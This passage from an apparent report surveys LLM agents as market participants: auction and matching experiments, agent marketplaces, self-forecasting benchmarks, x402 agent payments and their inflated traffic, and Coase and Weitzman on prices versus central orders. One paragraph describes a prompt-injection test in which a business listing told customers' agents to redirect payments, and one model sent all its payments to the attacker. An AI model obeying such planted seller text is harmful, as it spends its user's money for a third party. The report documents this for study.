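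- **Continuous double auction.** Agents arrive in random order, once per period, and can accept a standing offer or post one of their own.
- **Posted offers.** Sellers post prices, and each buyer picks one or passes.
- **Posted bids.** Buyers post prices, and each seller picks one or passes.
- **Bilateral bargaining.** Agents meet in random pairs, each side names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

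The table gives the percentage of the 120 that the traders realised. Each model's figure comes from ten markets of five periods.

| Rules | Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
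| Posted bids | 66.2 | 85.8 | 68.0 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Random pairing prevents some gains even when agents make every trade that would benefit both sides. For example, a buyer with a value of 50 can't trade profitably with a seller whose cost is 85. Averaged over all pairings, agents that traded whenever both could gain would realise 101.25 of the 120, or 84.4 percent. The pairing rule therefore accounts for about 16 points of the loss in bilateral bargaining, and the prices that agents named account for the other 28. Gemini came within four points of that 84.4 percent, while Claude realised less than half of what its pairings allowed. The rules may also explain some of the 28 points, because a buyer that bids its full value gives up profit and so has a reason to bid less.

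With posted offers, each seller has one unit and the buyers choose simultaneously, so if all four buyers pick the cheapest offer, three of them get nothing. On average, the agents completed only 1.52 of the three possible trades. The agents who set the prices also left a surprisingly large share of the gains to the other side. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3 percent when buyers posted them. This looks like a weakness of the agents, since setting the price ought to be an advantage.

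Call markets require the least from agents, which only have to name a price. Honest orders would realise 100 percent of the possible gains from trade, so any loss comes from bids that were too low or asks that were too high. Three of the four models lost less than 8 percentage points. Matching orders centrally seems to help people too. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which prices converged because of central clearing, not central price information.

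In the continuous auction, agents also had to judge when to trade, and each had only one turn per period. LiCalzi and colleagues had found that random traders also do much worse with a single chance. Gemini's 35.2 percent may therefore reflect the rules as well as the model, though GPT-5 reached 89.1 percent under the same rules.

### Rules that reward honesty

Many auction rules work only if agents recognise that honesty is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether LLM agents recognise this in markets without prices, where five agents on one side chose partners from five on the other, as job seekers choose employers. The experiments used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three scenarios (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and five sets of preferences, with 100 trials of each combination.

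When the agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, no combination produced stable matchings in more than 60 percent of trials. Under the deferred acceptance algorithm, every combination did so in at least 86 percent. Negotiation worked better when agents could choose whom to talk to, and three combinations then produced stable matchings in 99 or 100 percent of trials.

Under deferred acceptance, an agent on the side that makes offers can't gain by misreporting its preferences. The language models reported theirs truthfully about 95 percent of the time, in settings where human subjects had done so about 55 percent of the time. This is encouraging for second-price auctions, which also depend on agents recognizing that honesty is their best strategy, but Hoshino and colleagues didn't test auctions.

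Many agents also misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which was once common in school admissions. The mechanism makes acceptances final in every round, so an agent rejected by a popular partner may find its second choice already taken. Agents lied to avoid this, and they often got better partners as a result. Smarter agents would probably exploit the mechanism even more, so fixing the problem requires changing the rules.

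Other false reports were mistakes. Under top trading cycles, in which agents in effect swap priorities with one another, misreporting can't help an agent, yet Gemini typically reported truthfully only 70 to 90 percent of the time. Agents were also somewhat less truthful when the researchers presented the same problem as a job market instead of a school or nursery market. A better model might avoid both errors.

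### Choosing among hundreds of sellers

Agents in those experiments already knew whom they could trade with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents had to search for businesses, question them and choose an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers valued a fully satisfied request at twice the average price of the items, and anything less at zero. If flautas cost 11 dollars on average and the customer pays 10, the customer gains 12 dollars when the restaurant meets every requirement and loses 10 dollars when it has no live music.

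When the search tool returned the three best matches, several models came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, most of the proprietary models still did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may be capable of better results, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning.

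In this test, only the list of search results grew, not the market, though Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a decline with scale. Most models contacted few businesses however many they saw. Microsoft's companion article, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred businesses, but its welfare score still fell from 1,700 to 1,350.

The customers' agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B always did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 93.3 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 86.7 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each model may have made as few as 15 choices, but the preference is too strong to be due to chance.

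This habit weakens price competition. A restaurant that cuts its price from 10 to 8 dollars gains nothing if the customer's agent has already paid 10 to a faster one. This gives restaurants a reason to invest in faster replies instead of lower prices. Better models might learn to wait, but the marketplace could also hold proposals for a minute and deliver them together, as a call market does with orders. That would probably help the proprietary models, which Microsoft found had no strong preference for any position in a list of search results.

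Delivering proposals together wouldn't protect an agent that believes whatever sellers write. In some tests, a business's description contained instructions for customers' agents (prompt injection), and GPT-4o sent all its payments to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation the researchers tried, so models can at least learn to resist such attacks.

### What an agent knows about its own abilities

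An agent needs to know more about itself to bid for work than to order lunch, because it has to estimate its chance of success and its costs. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 dollars. A cheap agent spends 1 dollar per attempt and can do half of all tasks, while an expensive agent spends 3 dollars and can do 80 percent. Whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can. After costs, always using the cheap agent yields an average of 4 dollars per task, while always using the expensive agent or running both yields 5.

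If each agent knew exactly which tasks it could do and bid only on those, the cheap agent would do half the tasks and the expensive one 80 percent of the rest, and the average would rise to $7.30. Fradkin and Krishnan prove in *MarketBench* that a market of this kind never does worse than the fixed rules. Its advantage comes entirely from the agents' knowledge of which tasks they can do.

To measure how much of this knowledge current models have, Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python software with automated tests. Before any attempt, six models estimated their chance of solving each task in one try and how many tokens they would use.

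| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens expected | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

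The models had almost equal success rates but differed greatly in confidence. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than using each model's average success rate as the forecast for every task. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. *MarketBench* gives the median ratio of expected to actual tokens as 0.02 in one place and 0.19 in another, and the figures in the table fit 0.19 better.

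Part of the error may come from the prompt, which included the problem and the test commands but apparently didn't describe the tools the model would have. GPT-5.2 solved 74 percent of a 50-task subset with good tools and 48 percent with poor ones, so its forecast of about 63 percent may have been a reasonable guess without that information.

### How overconfidence wins auctions

Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated a bid from each forecast. An agent receives its bid b only if it succeeds. It always pays its token cost, and it pays a penalty of 2 dollars if it fails. It breaks even when pb = cost + 2(1 − p), so the bid is

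b = (cost + 2(1 − p)) / p

Each agent bids alone against a secret reserve price drawn at random between 0 and 1 dollar. It wins if its bid is below the reserve, and it then works for the reserve price. With a token cost of 10 cents, three levels of confidence give these results:

| Stated chance of success | Bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | $1.33 | 0% |
| 0.80 | $0.625 | 37.5% |
| 0.93 | $0.26 | 74% |

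Suppose all three agents really succeed 80 percent of the time. The overconfident agent wins about twice as often as the accurate one, but it wins the additional auctions at prices below 62.5 cents and loses money on them on average. It earns about 0.2 cents per auction, compared with 5.6 cents for the accurate agent. The underconfident agent never wins. Errors about token spending matter less. If the accurate agent expected to spend 2 cents on tokens instead of 10, its bid would fall only from 62.5 to 52.5 cents.

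The simulation with the models' own forecasts showed the same pattern. Gemini won 84.6 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 percent, although each solved 80.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve.

Gemini's reported profit of 30.3 cents per task is harder to explain. If it failed at its usual rate on the tasks it won, penalties alone would cost it about 33 cents per task, nearly as much as it could be paid. Either it failed mostly on tasks where it bid high, which is unlikely given its poor forecasts, or the simulation charged less than the full penalty. The winning rates are therefore better evidence than the profits.

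Telling the models about their own history improved their forecasts. Before each forecast, a model received its success rate on the other tasks, along with its usual overconfidence or underconfidence and its usual error in estimating tokens. Average stated confidence rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 percent. But average profit barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents, and the forecasts were still slightly worse than predicting the average success rate for every task.

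The history corrected the agents' overall confidence but didn't help them predict which tasks they would fail. If every agent reports 80 percent confidence on every task, the bids contain no private information, and the operator could assign the work from a table of past results. Training models to judge individual tasks might solve this, but changing the auction rule can't, because the bidders would still lack that knowledge.

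### A market for coding tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a working system in which the six models bid on 50 of the tasks. Each bid contained an asking price and a stated chance of success p. The system gave the task to the model with the highest score:

score = p × (value − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

If that model failed, a different one got a second attempt. The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone, also with two attempts, solved 24. The difference was not statistically significant and may have come from using several models rather than the bidding.

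To separate these explanations, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router, GPT-5.2-pro, which read the task descriptions and assigned each task to one of the same six models. The models solved 27 tasks with the router but only 23 in a new run of the market, mainly because Gemini won tasks with confident bids and then did them badly. When the bidders received their own histories, they solved 28.

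Two runs of nominally the same market thus differed by six tasks, more than the market and the router differed in either run. The experiment is too small to show whether the market or the router is better. Tools mattered more than the method of assignment. GPT-5.2 solved 37 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, and 24 when it had to submit a single patch per attempt.

### Better bargainers

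A more capable agent can get its owner a better deal without making the market work better. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's own account of an experiment with its models and employees, offers evidence that more capable agents get better deals. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then negotiated for them in a Slack channel, without asking them to approve any deal. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

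Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received 2.68 dollars more on average, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. The median price was 12 dollars, so these differences are large. The same buyer paid 38 dollars for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and 65 dollars when Opus did.

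Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated deals by Haiku and Opus as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other preferred the results of their Haiku run. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. It also had no significant effect on sale prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

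Project Deal shows that agents can find partners and agree on trades in ordinary language, but it is much weaker evidence that they can coordinate through prices. The extra money an Opus seller received came from the buyer, so it didn't make the group richer. If a bicycle's price depends on which model sells it, other agents can learn little from that price about how scarce bicycles are. Anthropic did not report what share of the possible gains from trade the agents achieved.

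Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) did measure this with newer models, in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. They repeated one of Vernon Smith's 1962 designs, in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers trade in a continuous double auction with an equilibrium price of 2 dollars. Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns, with agents chosen at random to act. The table shows the change from the first round to the fifth, averaged over ten markets per model. Smith's figures come from one classroom market.

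| Traders | Trades per round | Distance from equilibrium price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 to 4.1 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 83% to 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 47% to 67% |
| Smith's students | 5 to 6 | 11.8% to 3.5% | not reported |

None of the models matched the students, and the smallest came closest. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents held out for better prices. They often improved an offer by one cent and let the round end without accepting one. At that rate, closing a one-dollar gap between the best bid and the best ask takes 100 turns. Even Gode and Sunder's random traders did better in their own markets, as long as they were prevented from trading at a loss. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) discusses prices above the competitive level among AI sellers.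 Struski and colleagues say such prices need not be a sign of collusion if the agents don't reliably reach competitive prices in the first place.

These experiments don't establish that smaller models make better traders. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design theirs to test model size, and in Chupilkin's markets GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules. But the markets with GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in any of these experiments (the tested version dates from March 2026), were the least efficient of the three. Waiting for a better price can make sense for one agent but hurt the group, so more capable models won't necessarily stop doing it.

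An exchange could make this haggling less attractive by requiring each offer to improve on the last by at least ten cents, or by collecting sealed orders and clearing them all at once. GPT-5 realised 98.2 percent of the possible gains in Chupilkin's call market, but neither study tested GPT-5.4 under such rules.

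## What payment systems and marketplaces for AI agents exist?

A better-designed exchange would help GPT-5.4's agents only if someone ran it and the agents had money to spend there. Since 2025, companies have worked mainly on payments, and several systems now let a program buy something without a person completing the checkout. Most marketplaces where agents bid against each other are still only designs.

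### Designs on paper

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone built it for a purpose, and emergent if it grew up as people adopted agents. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. Economy of Minds, for example, is intentional and almost impermeable, since its agents' money buys nothing outside the training run. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, a huge emergent economy will form, so permeable that a crash among agents could spread to the human economy.

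One proposal is to partly insulate the agent economy from the wider economy by giving agents their own currency, with some human control over its exchange for ordinary money. Complete separation would make the agent economy useless, because agents also have to buy from people and businesses. No single company can decide how separate the two economies are, because that depends on everyone who connects agents to the outside.

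In one of the paper's examples of what such a currency could do, two personal assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The other assistant pays the one that gives way, which can then spend the money on another request that matters more to its user. The paper also proposes auctions for dividing resources, and "mission economies" that would direct large amounts of computing toward a shared goal. Prices could allocate the work in a mission economy, but choosing the mission would first require a collective decision.

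*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, modelled on the exchanges that auction advertising space in under 100 milliseconds while a web page loads. The exchange would announce a task to "hubs", which each manage a team of agents, and score their bids on price, quality, time and risk. If too few hubs could bid, the exchange would assign the work directly at a price based on past trades. That might prevent the collapses that Gemp and colleagues saw when an agent had no competitor, but it would also make the exchange an orchestrator that decides who does the work.

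In a simulation, the auction achieved an average quality of 0.934, compared with 0.929 for random assignment and 0.939 for two other simple rules. Yang and colleagues report that the auction beat random assignment by 0.42 standard deviations, but the averages and standard deviations they list imply less than 0.1. Choosing agents well could improve quality only slightly, since nine of the ten had success rates above 98 percent. The simulation also assumed honest reports and perfect information, and its "auction" was a scoring formula applied to known profiles, so it provides almost no evidence about whether bidding can reveal private information.

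Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine how agents will affect markets in general. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Agents reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also make it easier to find out what people want, so market designs that used to require too much effort may become practical. Shahidi and colleagues expect new problems too, including price obfuscation, which makes prices harder to compare, and congestion like that in Imas and Krishnan's simulation, where contractors answered only 2 percent of requests. They leave the net effect on welfare open.

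### One payment, step by step

The most widely used payment protocol for agents is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that web engineers reserved in 1997 for paid content. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, and FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describe the steps:

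1. The agent requests the forecast from a server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, an address to pay and the currencies it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent, usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, which is a company that processes x402 payments, checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain.
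6. The server sends the forecast.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and no person approves the payment. The agent can refuse the quoted price and try another server, but these steps don't include a way to make a counter-offer.

The facilitator pays a network fee, known as gas, to record each transfer on a blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that gas for 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample, is a tenth of a cent. Since January 2026, the largest facilitator on Base, the Coinbase blockchain that carries most x402 payments, has also charged a fee per payment. A quarter of a cent would add 25% to the price of a one-cent forecast, but a fixed card fee would be far more than the full price of the forecast.

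The payment itself seems to be fast. Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement* gives a payment time of 200 milliseconds on Base, compared with one to three business days for an ordinary US bank transfer. This is a vendor's claim, not an independent measurement. But even at ten seconds per payment, the last supplier in the earlier chain of five would wait less than a minute instead of five days.

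Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that x402 and two similar protocols authorise payments without establishing that the work meets the buyer's requirements. An agent can therefore pay quickly and still receive a bad forecast. An escrow service can hold the money until an evaluator approves the work, but the evaluator may approve bad work. None of the twelve systems and standards that Sun and colleagues compared fully met their criterion for keeping bad work from being accepted.

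A buyer could also look up the seller's record in a public registry of agents' identities and reputations, such as the one defined by the draft standard ERC-8004. Registration can confirm who a seller is, but not whether it can do the job. According to Hodge, owners don't have to claim their agents in such registries, most haven't done so, and nobody verifies the claims.

### Limits on what an agent may spend

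The x402 steps do not include a budget, so an agent can spend whatever its wallet holds unless the wallet's software sets a limit. Other systems add a spending limit on top of the payment or build one into it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a merchant or payment company verify that the user authorised a purchase. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed. In Google's 2025 version, an intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as running shoes for at most $120, and a cart mandate records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price. A related protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, ACP, lets people complete purchases inside a conversation with an assistant.

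Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) is meant for programs that pay other programs. According to Dune, a blockchain-data company that sells through MPP, an agent can open a "session" by authorising a maximum amount, then make many tiny payments up to that limit without a blockchain transaction for each.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, which builds on x402, gives an agent a budget for a whole project. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a maker of granola bars gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign. The money has to cover advertising, images, music and a script. Roberts doesn't explain how Mastercard enforces the limit.

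A spending limit gives an agent the binding budget that a market requires. But it can't stop the agent from overpaying within that budget, as Gjerstad and Shachat's objection implies. For example, the granola agent could spend $390 on one song.

### How much of the traffic is genuine?

Since May 2026, press reports have put x402's total at about 165 million payments worth roughly $50 million. FintecDaily repeated these figures in October, citing the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis. *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which Visa commissioned, gives a much lower value because it leaves out payments identified as tests or wash trading, in which people trade with themselves.

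| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period, upper bound | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | x402 to April 2026, without identified tests and wash trades | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

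The press figures are therefore about right as a raw total, though their count of payments is probably somewhat low. The raw total also depends on what counts as x402, because an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment of that form on five blockchains, which gives a total of $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone. Almost all of it went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

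Visa's own totals give an average x402 payment of about 14 cents, so its statement that the average is a fraction of a cent can't be right. Most payments are small. FintecDaily reports that 87 percent of those on Base were for 10 cents or less, but TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that payments above a dollar make up 95 percent of the value there.

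Most of these payments weren't purchases from an independent seller. Ling and colleagues traced the flow of money on Base. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money provably never left a closed group of wallets. They called it internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets, usually linked by a common source of funding.

| Kind of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
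|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In the largest internal group, run by an operator called lnpay, one funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. The wallets then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the funder. This cost the operator about $7,000. Operators have a reason to do this because public rankings list services by number of payments, and some crypto tokens are promoted using these counts. Ling and colleagues do not call every internal payment fake, since a platform may hold wallets on behalf of real customers.

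The paper concludes that independent payments on Base were worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only money shown to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, while the upper figure includes all payments that could not be proved fictitious. Even the upper figure is less than half of the total.

An independent payment may not come from an AI agent, because a simple script can go through the same six steps. Hodge removed suspicious payments, which left $25.6 million, and then looked for payers that behaved like agents, for example by paying varying amounts. These payers accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Hodge acknowledges that the test misses agents that repeatedly buy the same thing, and there may be many of those.

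These counts also exclude purchases that agents make by card. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts in October 2026 that the sudden popularity of personal agents was "a bit of a turning point". If so, x402 data will include only part of the growth.

### Prices that don't move

Agents can pay each other quickly with these systems, but they can learn about scarcity from prices, as Hayek's tin users did, only if prices change with supply and demand. If a forecast always costs one cent, agents can't tell from the price that the server is overloaded.

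Most x402 prices appear to be fixed. Ling and colleagues describe tiny fixed-price payments as the norm, such as an agent paying a tenth of a cent for every call to a service. They found 25,411 offers in Coinbase's catalogue, and only 259 of them, about 1 percent, used x402's scheme for variable charges. One address that had never received a payment accounted for 185 of these.

No count shows how many sellers change their prices with demand. There could be more of them than these figures suggest, because you can't tell from one snapshot of a catalogue whether a seller posts a new price every hour. The protocol allows this because a server can quote a new price in every 402 reply, so an overloaded server could charge three cents instead of one.

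The outage example shows how a fixed price can send machines to less urgent work. Suppose the exchange had kept the price at $2 after the data centre failed and had given the 750 machines to agents in random order. On average, 100 of the 400 customer-service agents would have gone without, while about 187 archive agents, which could easily have waited, would have got machines. The machines would have produced about $4,520 of value instead of $5,400, a loss of 16 percent. The agents would have learned of the shortage from failed requests, which don't help an agent judge whether its own work is urgent enough to justify trying again.

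The gas fee for an x402 payment rises when the network is congested, but the facilitator pays it, so the agent has no reason to wait until the network is less busy.

Software on x402 seems to make fewer payments when fees rise. The number of daily payments fell by about 684,000 on 1 January 2026, when the largest facilitator began charging its fee. Some operators were winding down their wallets in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. The fee probably discouraged fake traffic more than real purchases.

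Some newer designs let agents bargain over prices. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a directory in which each agent publishes a price list and an orchestrator may negotiate within a range set by the user. Prices would then differ between buyers, but as with the folding bicycle in Project Deal, a higher price might mean only that the seller had the better negotiator.

Even if prices changed, they could shift demand between sellers only if buyers compared sellers. Ling and colleagues examined the 40 busiest recipients on Base and found that the typical pair had no payers in common. Recipients also rarely sent money back to their payers or on to others. An ordinary billing system can produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the payments are fake. But if buyers deal with only one seller, they can't respond to a price rise by switching to another with spare capacity.

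For now, x402 and similar systems provide two of the things a market needs, a common unit of account and a way to pay. Whoever programmed the agents to call a particular service still does most of the coordinating.

### Who funds the agents and who can stop them

An agent's money comes from a person or company, like the $400 from the granola maker. Many agents don't hold their own money, because wallet platforms commonly keep their customers' wallets and top them up from one central account. On Solana, one funder made the first deposit into 57 percent of the wallets that paid through x402. Whoever funds the wallets can redirect a large group of agents by changing their budgets, without changing prices.

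Several companies can also stop a payment. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the value moved through x402 was in USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving it. TFTC, a site that favours Bitcoin, objects that every such payment on Base depends on two trusted parties, the token's issuer and Coinbase, which controls the network. A facilitator can decline to process a payment, and the largest handles 64 percent of payments on Base. Banks and card networks have similar powers over card payments.

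Freezing accounts is useful when an agent goes wrong, especially since these payments are hard to reverse. Visa notes that the rules for disputed card payments assume that a person placed one clear order, and that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. But a market that depends on a few companies can also fail when one of them does. If Circle blocked the central account of a large wallet platform by mistake, thousands of agents could lose access to their money at once, and each would see only that its own payments had stopped working.

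## When is central direction faster or better than prices?

A company that owns 1,000 agents can tell each one which job to take next, as an employer does with its staff, without paying it to accept. Since the 1930s, economists have studied when such orders work better than prices. This depends mostly on how much harm a slightly wrong price does and how much is lost while waiting for the right one.

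### Why firms give orders

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone sets up a firm if prices can direct production. Economists of his day described prices as coordinating all of production, but a workman who moves from one department to another goes because somebody ordered him to, not because relative prices have changed.

Coase argued that using prices has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Another cost arises when a buyer needs help over a long period but can't yet say what kind. An employment contract deals with this by setting only the limits on what the employer may direct and leaving the details for later.

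Central direction also becomes more expensive as a firm grows, because each additional transaction costs more to organise and managers make more mistakes about where to use resources. Coase concluded that a firm grows until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Suppose passing a piece of work between agents through a market costs 2 cents. A company's orchestrator handles the first hand-off for almost nothing, but each hand-off makes the next one 0.001 cents more expensive. The company should then direct 2,000 hand-offs itself and buy the rest.

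AI could move this boundary in either direction. Coase pointed out that most inventions change both kinds of cost. The telephone, for example, makes it easier both to deal with outside suppliers and to direct distant employees. In the example, halving the cost of market hand-offs would shrink the company's own share to 1,000, and halving the cost of orchestration would raise it to 4,000. Halving both would leave it at 2,000. Shahidi and colleagues may well be right that agents make markets cheaper to use, but that alone doesn't mean markets will replace firms.

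Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, observed that private firms almost never run themselves by setting internal prices and letting each division maximise its profit. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. Weitzman found this startling, given how often economists call prices superior, but thought the reason might be that firms exist because their activities affect one another in ways that prices handle badly.

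### Naming a price or naming a quantity

Weitzman's main question was how a planner should control an activity whose cost it doesn't know exactly. The planner can order a quantity, or set a price and let the producer choose the quantity. With perfect knowledge, both would give the same result. When costs are uncertain, an order fixes the quantity even if the work costs more than expected, while a price lets the producer adjust but leaves the planner unsure how much it will get.

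Suppose a company wants an agent to test software. It expects that at 20 hours of testing, another hour would cost 10 dollars and be worth 10 dollars, so 20 hours is the right amount. Each hour of testing raises the cost of the next by 2 dollars and lowers its value by 1 dollar. After the company has committed, every hour turns out to cost either 2 dollars more or 2 dollars less than expected, with equal probability.

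If the company ordered 20 hours, it gets 20 hours whether costs are high or low. If it offered 10 dollars an hour and costs are high, the agent stops at 19 hours because the 20th would cost 11 dollars. That hour would have been worth only 10.50, so the company and the agent together are 50 cents better off than under the order. If costs are low, the agent works a 21st hour that costs 9 dollars and is worth 9.50, so they again gain 50 cents.

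Now suppose each hour is worth 5 dollars less than the one before. The dropped hour would have cost 11 dollars but been worth 12.50, and the extra hour costs 9 dollars but is worth only 7.50. The order does better by 1.50 dollars in both cases.

Weitzman's formula covers both examples:

advantage of prices = s(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

Here s is the variance of the cost shock, C'' is how fast the cost of another unit rises, and B'' is how fast its value changes (negative when the value falls). With s = 4 and C'' = 2, the advantage of prices is 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = 0.5 when B'' is −1, and 4 × (−5 + 2) / 8 = −1.5 when B'' is −5. Prices are better when the cost of another unit rises faster than its value falls. The formula is exact when both change at a constant rate, as they do here, and a good approximation when the cost shock is small.

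Uncertainty about value doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts both methods equally, as long as it is unrelated to costs. But costs and value may rise together. During a cyberattack, machines may become expensive just when monitoring is most useful, and an agent that responds to a fixed price would then monitor less. In the first example, a covariance of 1 between the cost and value shocks is enough to eliminate the 50-cent advantage of prices.

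Weitzman thought that orders suit work whose parts have to match closely, such as making ball bearings. If a factory runs short of a specialised bearing, the machines and materials waiting for it stand idle, and the loss is far larger than the value of the missing bearings. If it makes too many, the surplus sits in storage. The value of another bearing therefore drops sharply at the number the factory needs, which makes B'' strongly negative. A reserve stock changes where the drop happens but doesn't remove it.

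The opposite case is a good that the company can buy or sell elsewhere in any amount at a fixed price. The value of another unit is then constant, so B'' is zero, and with the same costs prices do better by a full dollar. A company might sensibly use prices for standard machine-hours, which it can also rent from a cloud provider, and central orders for a data file that ten of its own agents are waiting for. Weitzman's analysis allows this mixture when cost shocks are independent, because the planner can then choose between a price and a quantity separately for each activity.

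### How AI agents change the comparison

The costs of AI work probably favour orders. Until a company runs out of machines, starting one more copy of an agent costs about as much as starting the one before, so C'' is small. A price slightly too low then brings in almost no work, and a price slightly too high brings in far too much. With C'' = 0.5 and B'' = −1, orders do better than prices by 4 dollars. Once every machine is busy, costs rise steeply and the choice hardly matters. With C'' = 20 and the same B'', prices do better by less than 10 cents.

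A company may also misjudge how strongly its agents will respond to a price. Suppose that in the first example the agent is equally likely to ignore the cost shock or to react twice as strongly as expected. Prices then lose their entire 50-cent advantage. This matters for agents built on language models because their trading habits differed greatly between models in experiments.

Adding agents can make prices perform better relative to orders, but only if the agents' costs differ. The next table uses the second example, in which orders beat a price by 1.50 dollars with one agent. As the number of agents grows, the total cost curve and the size of each agent's cost shock stay fixed.

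| Correlation between agents' cost shocks | 1 agent | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
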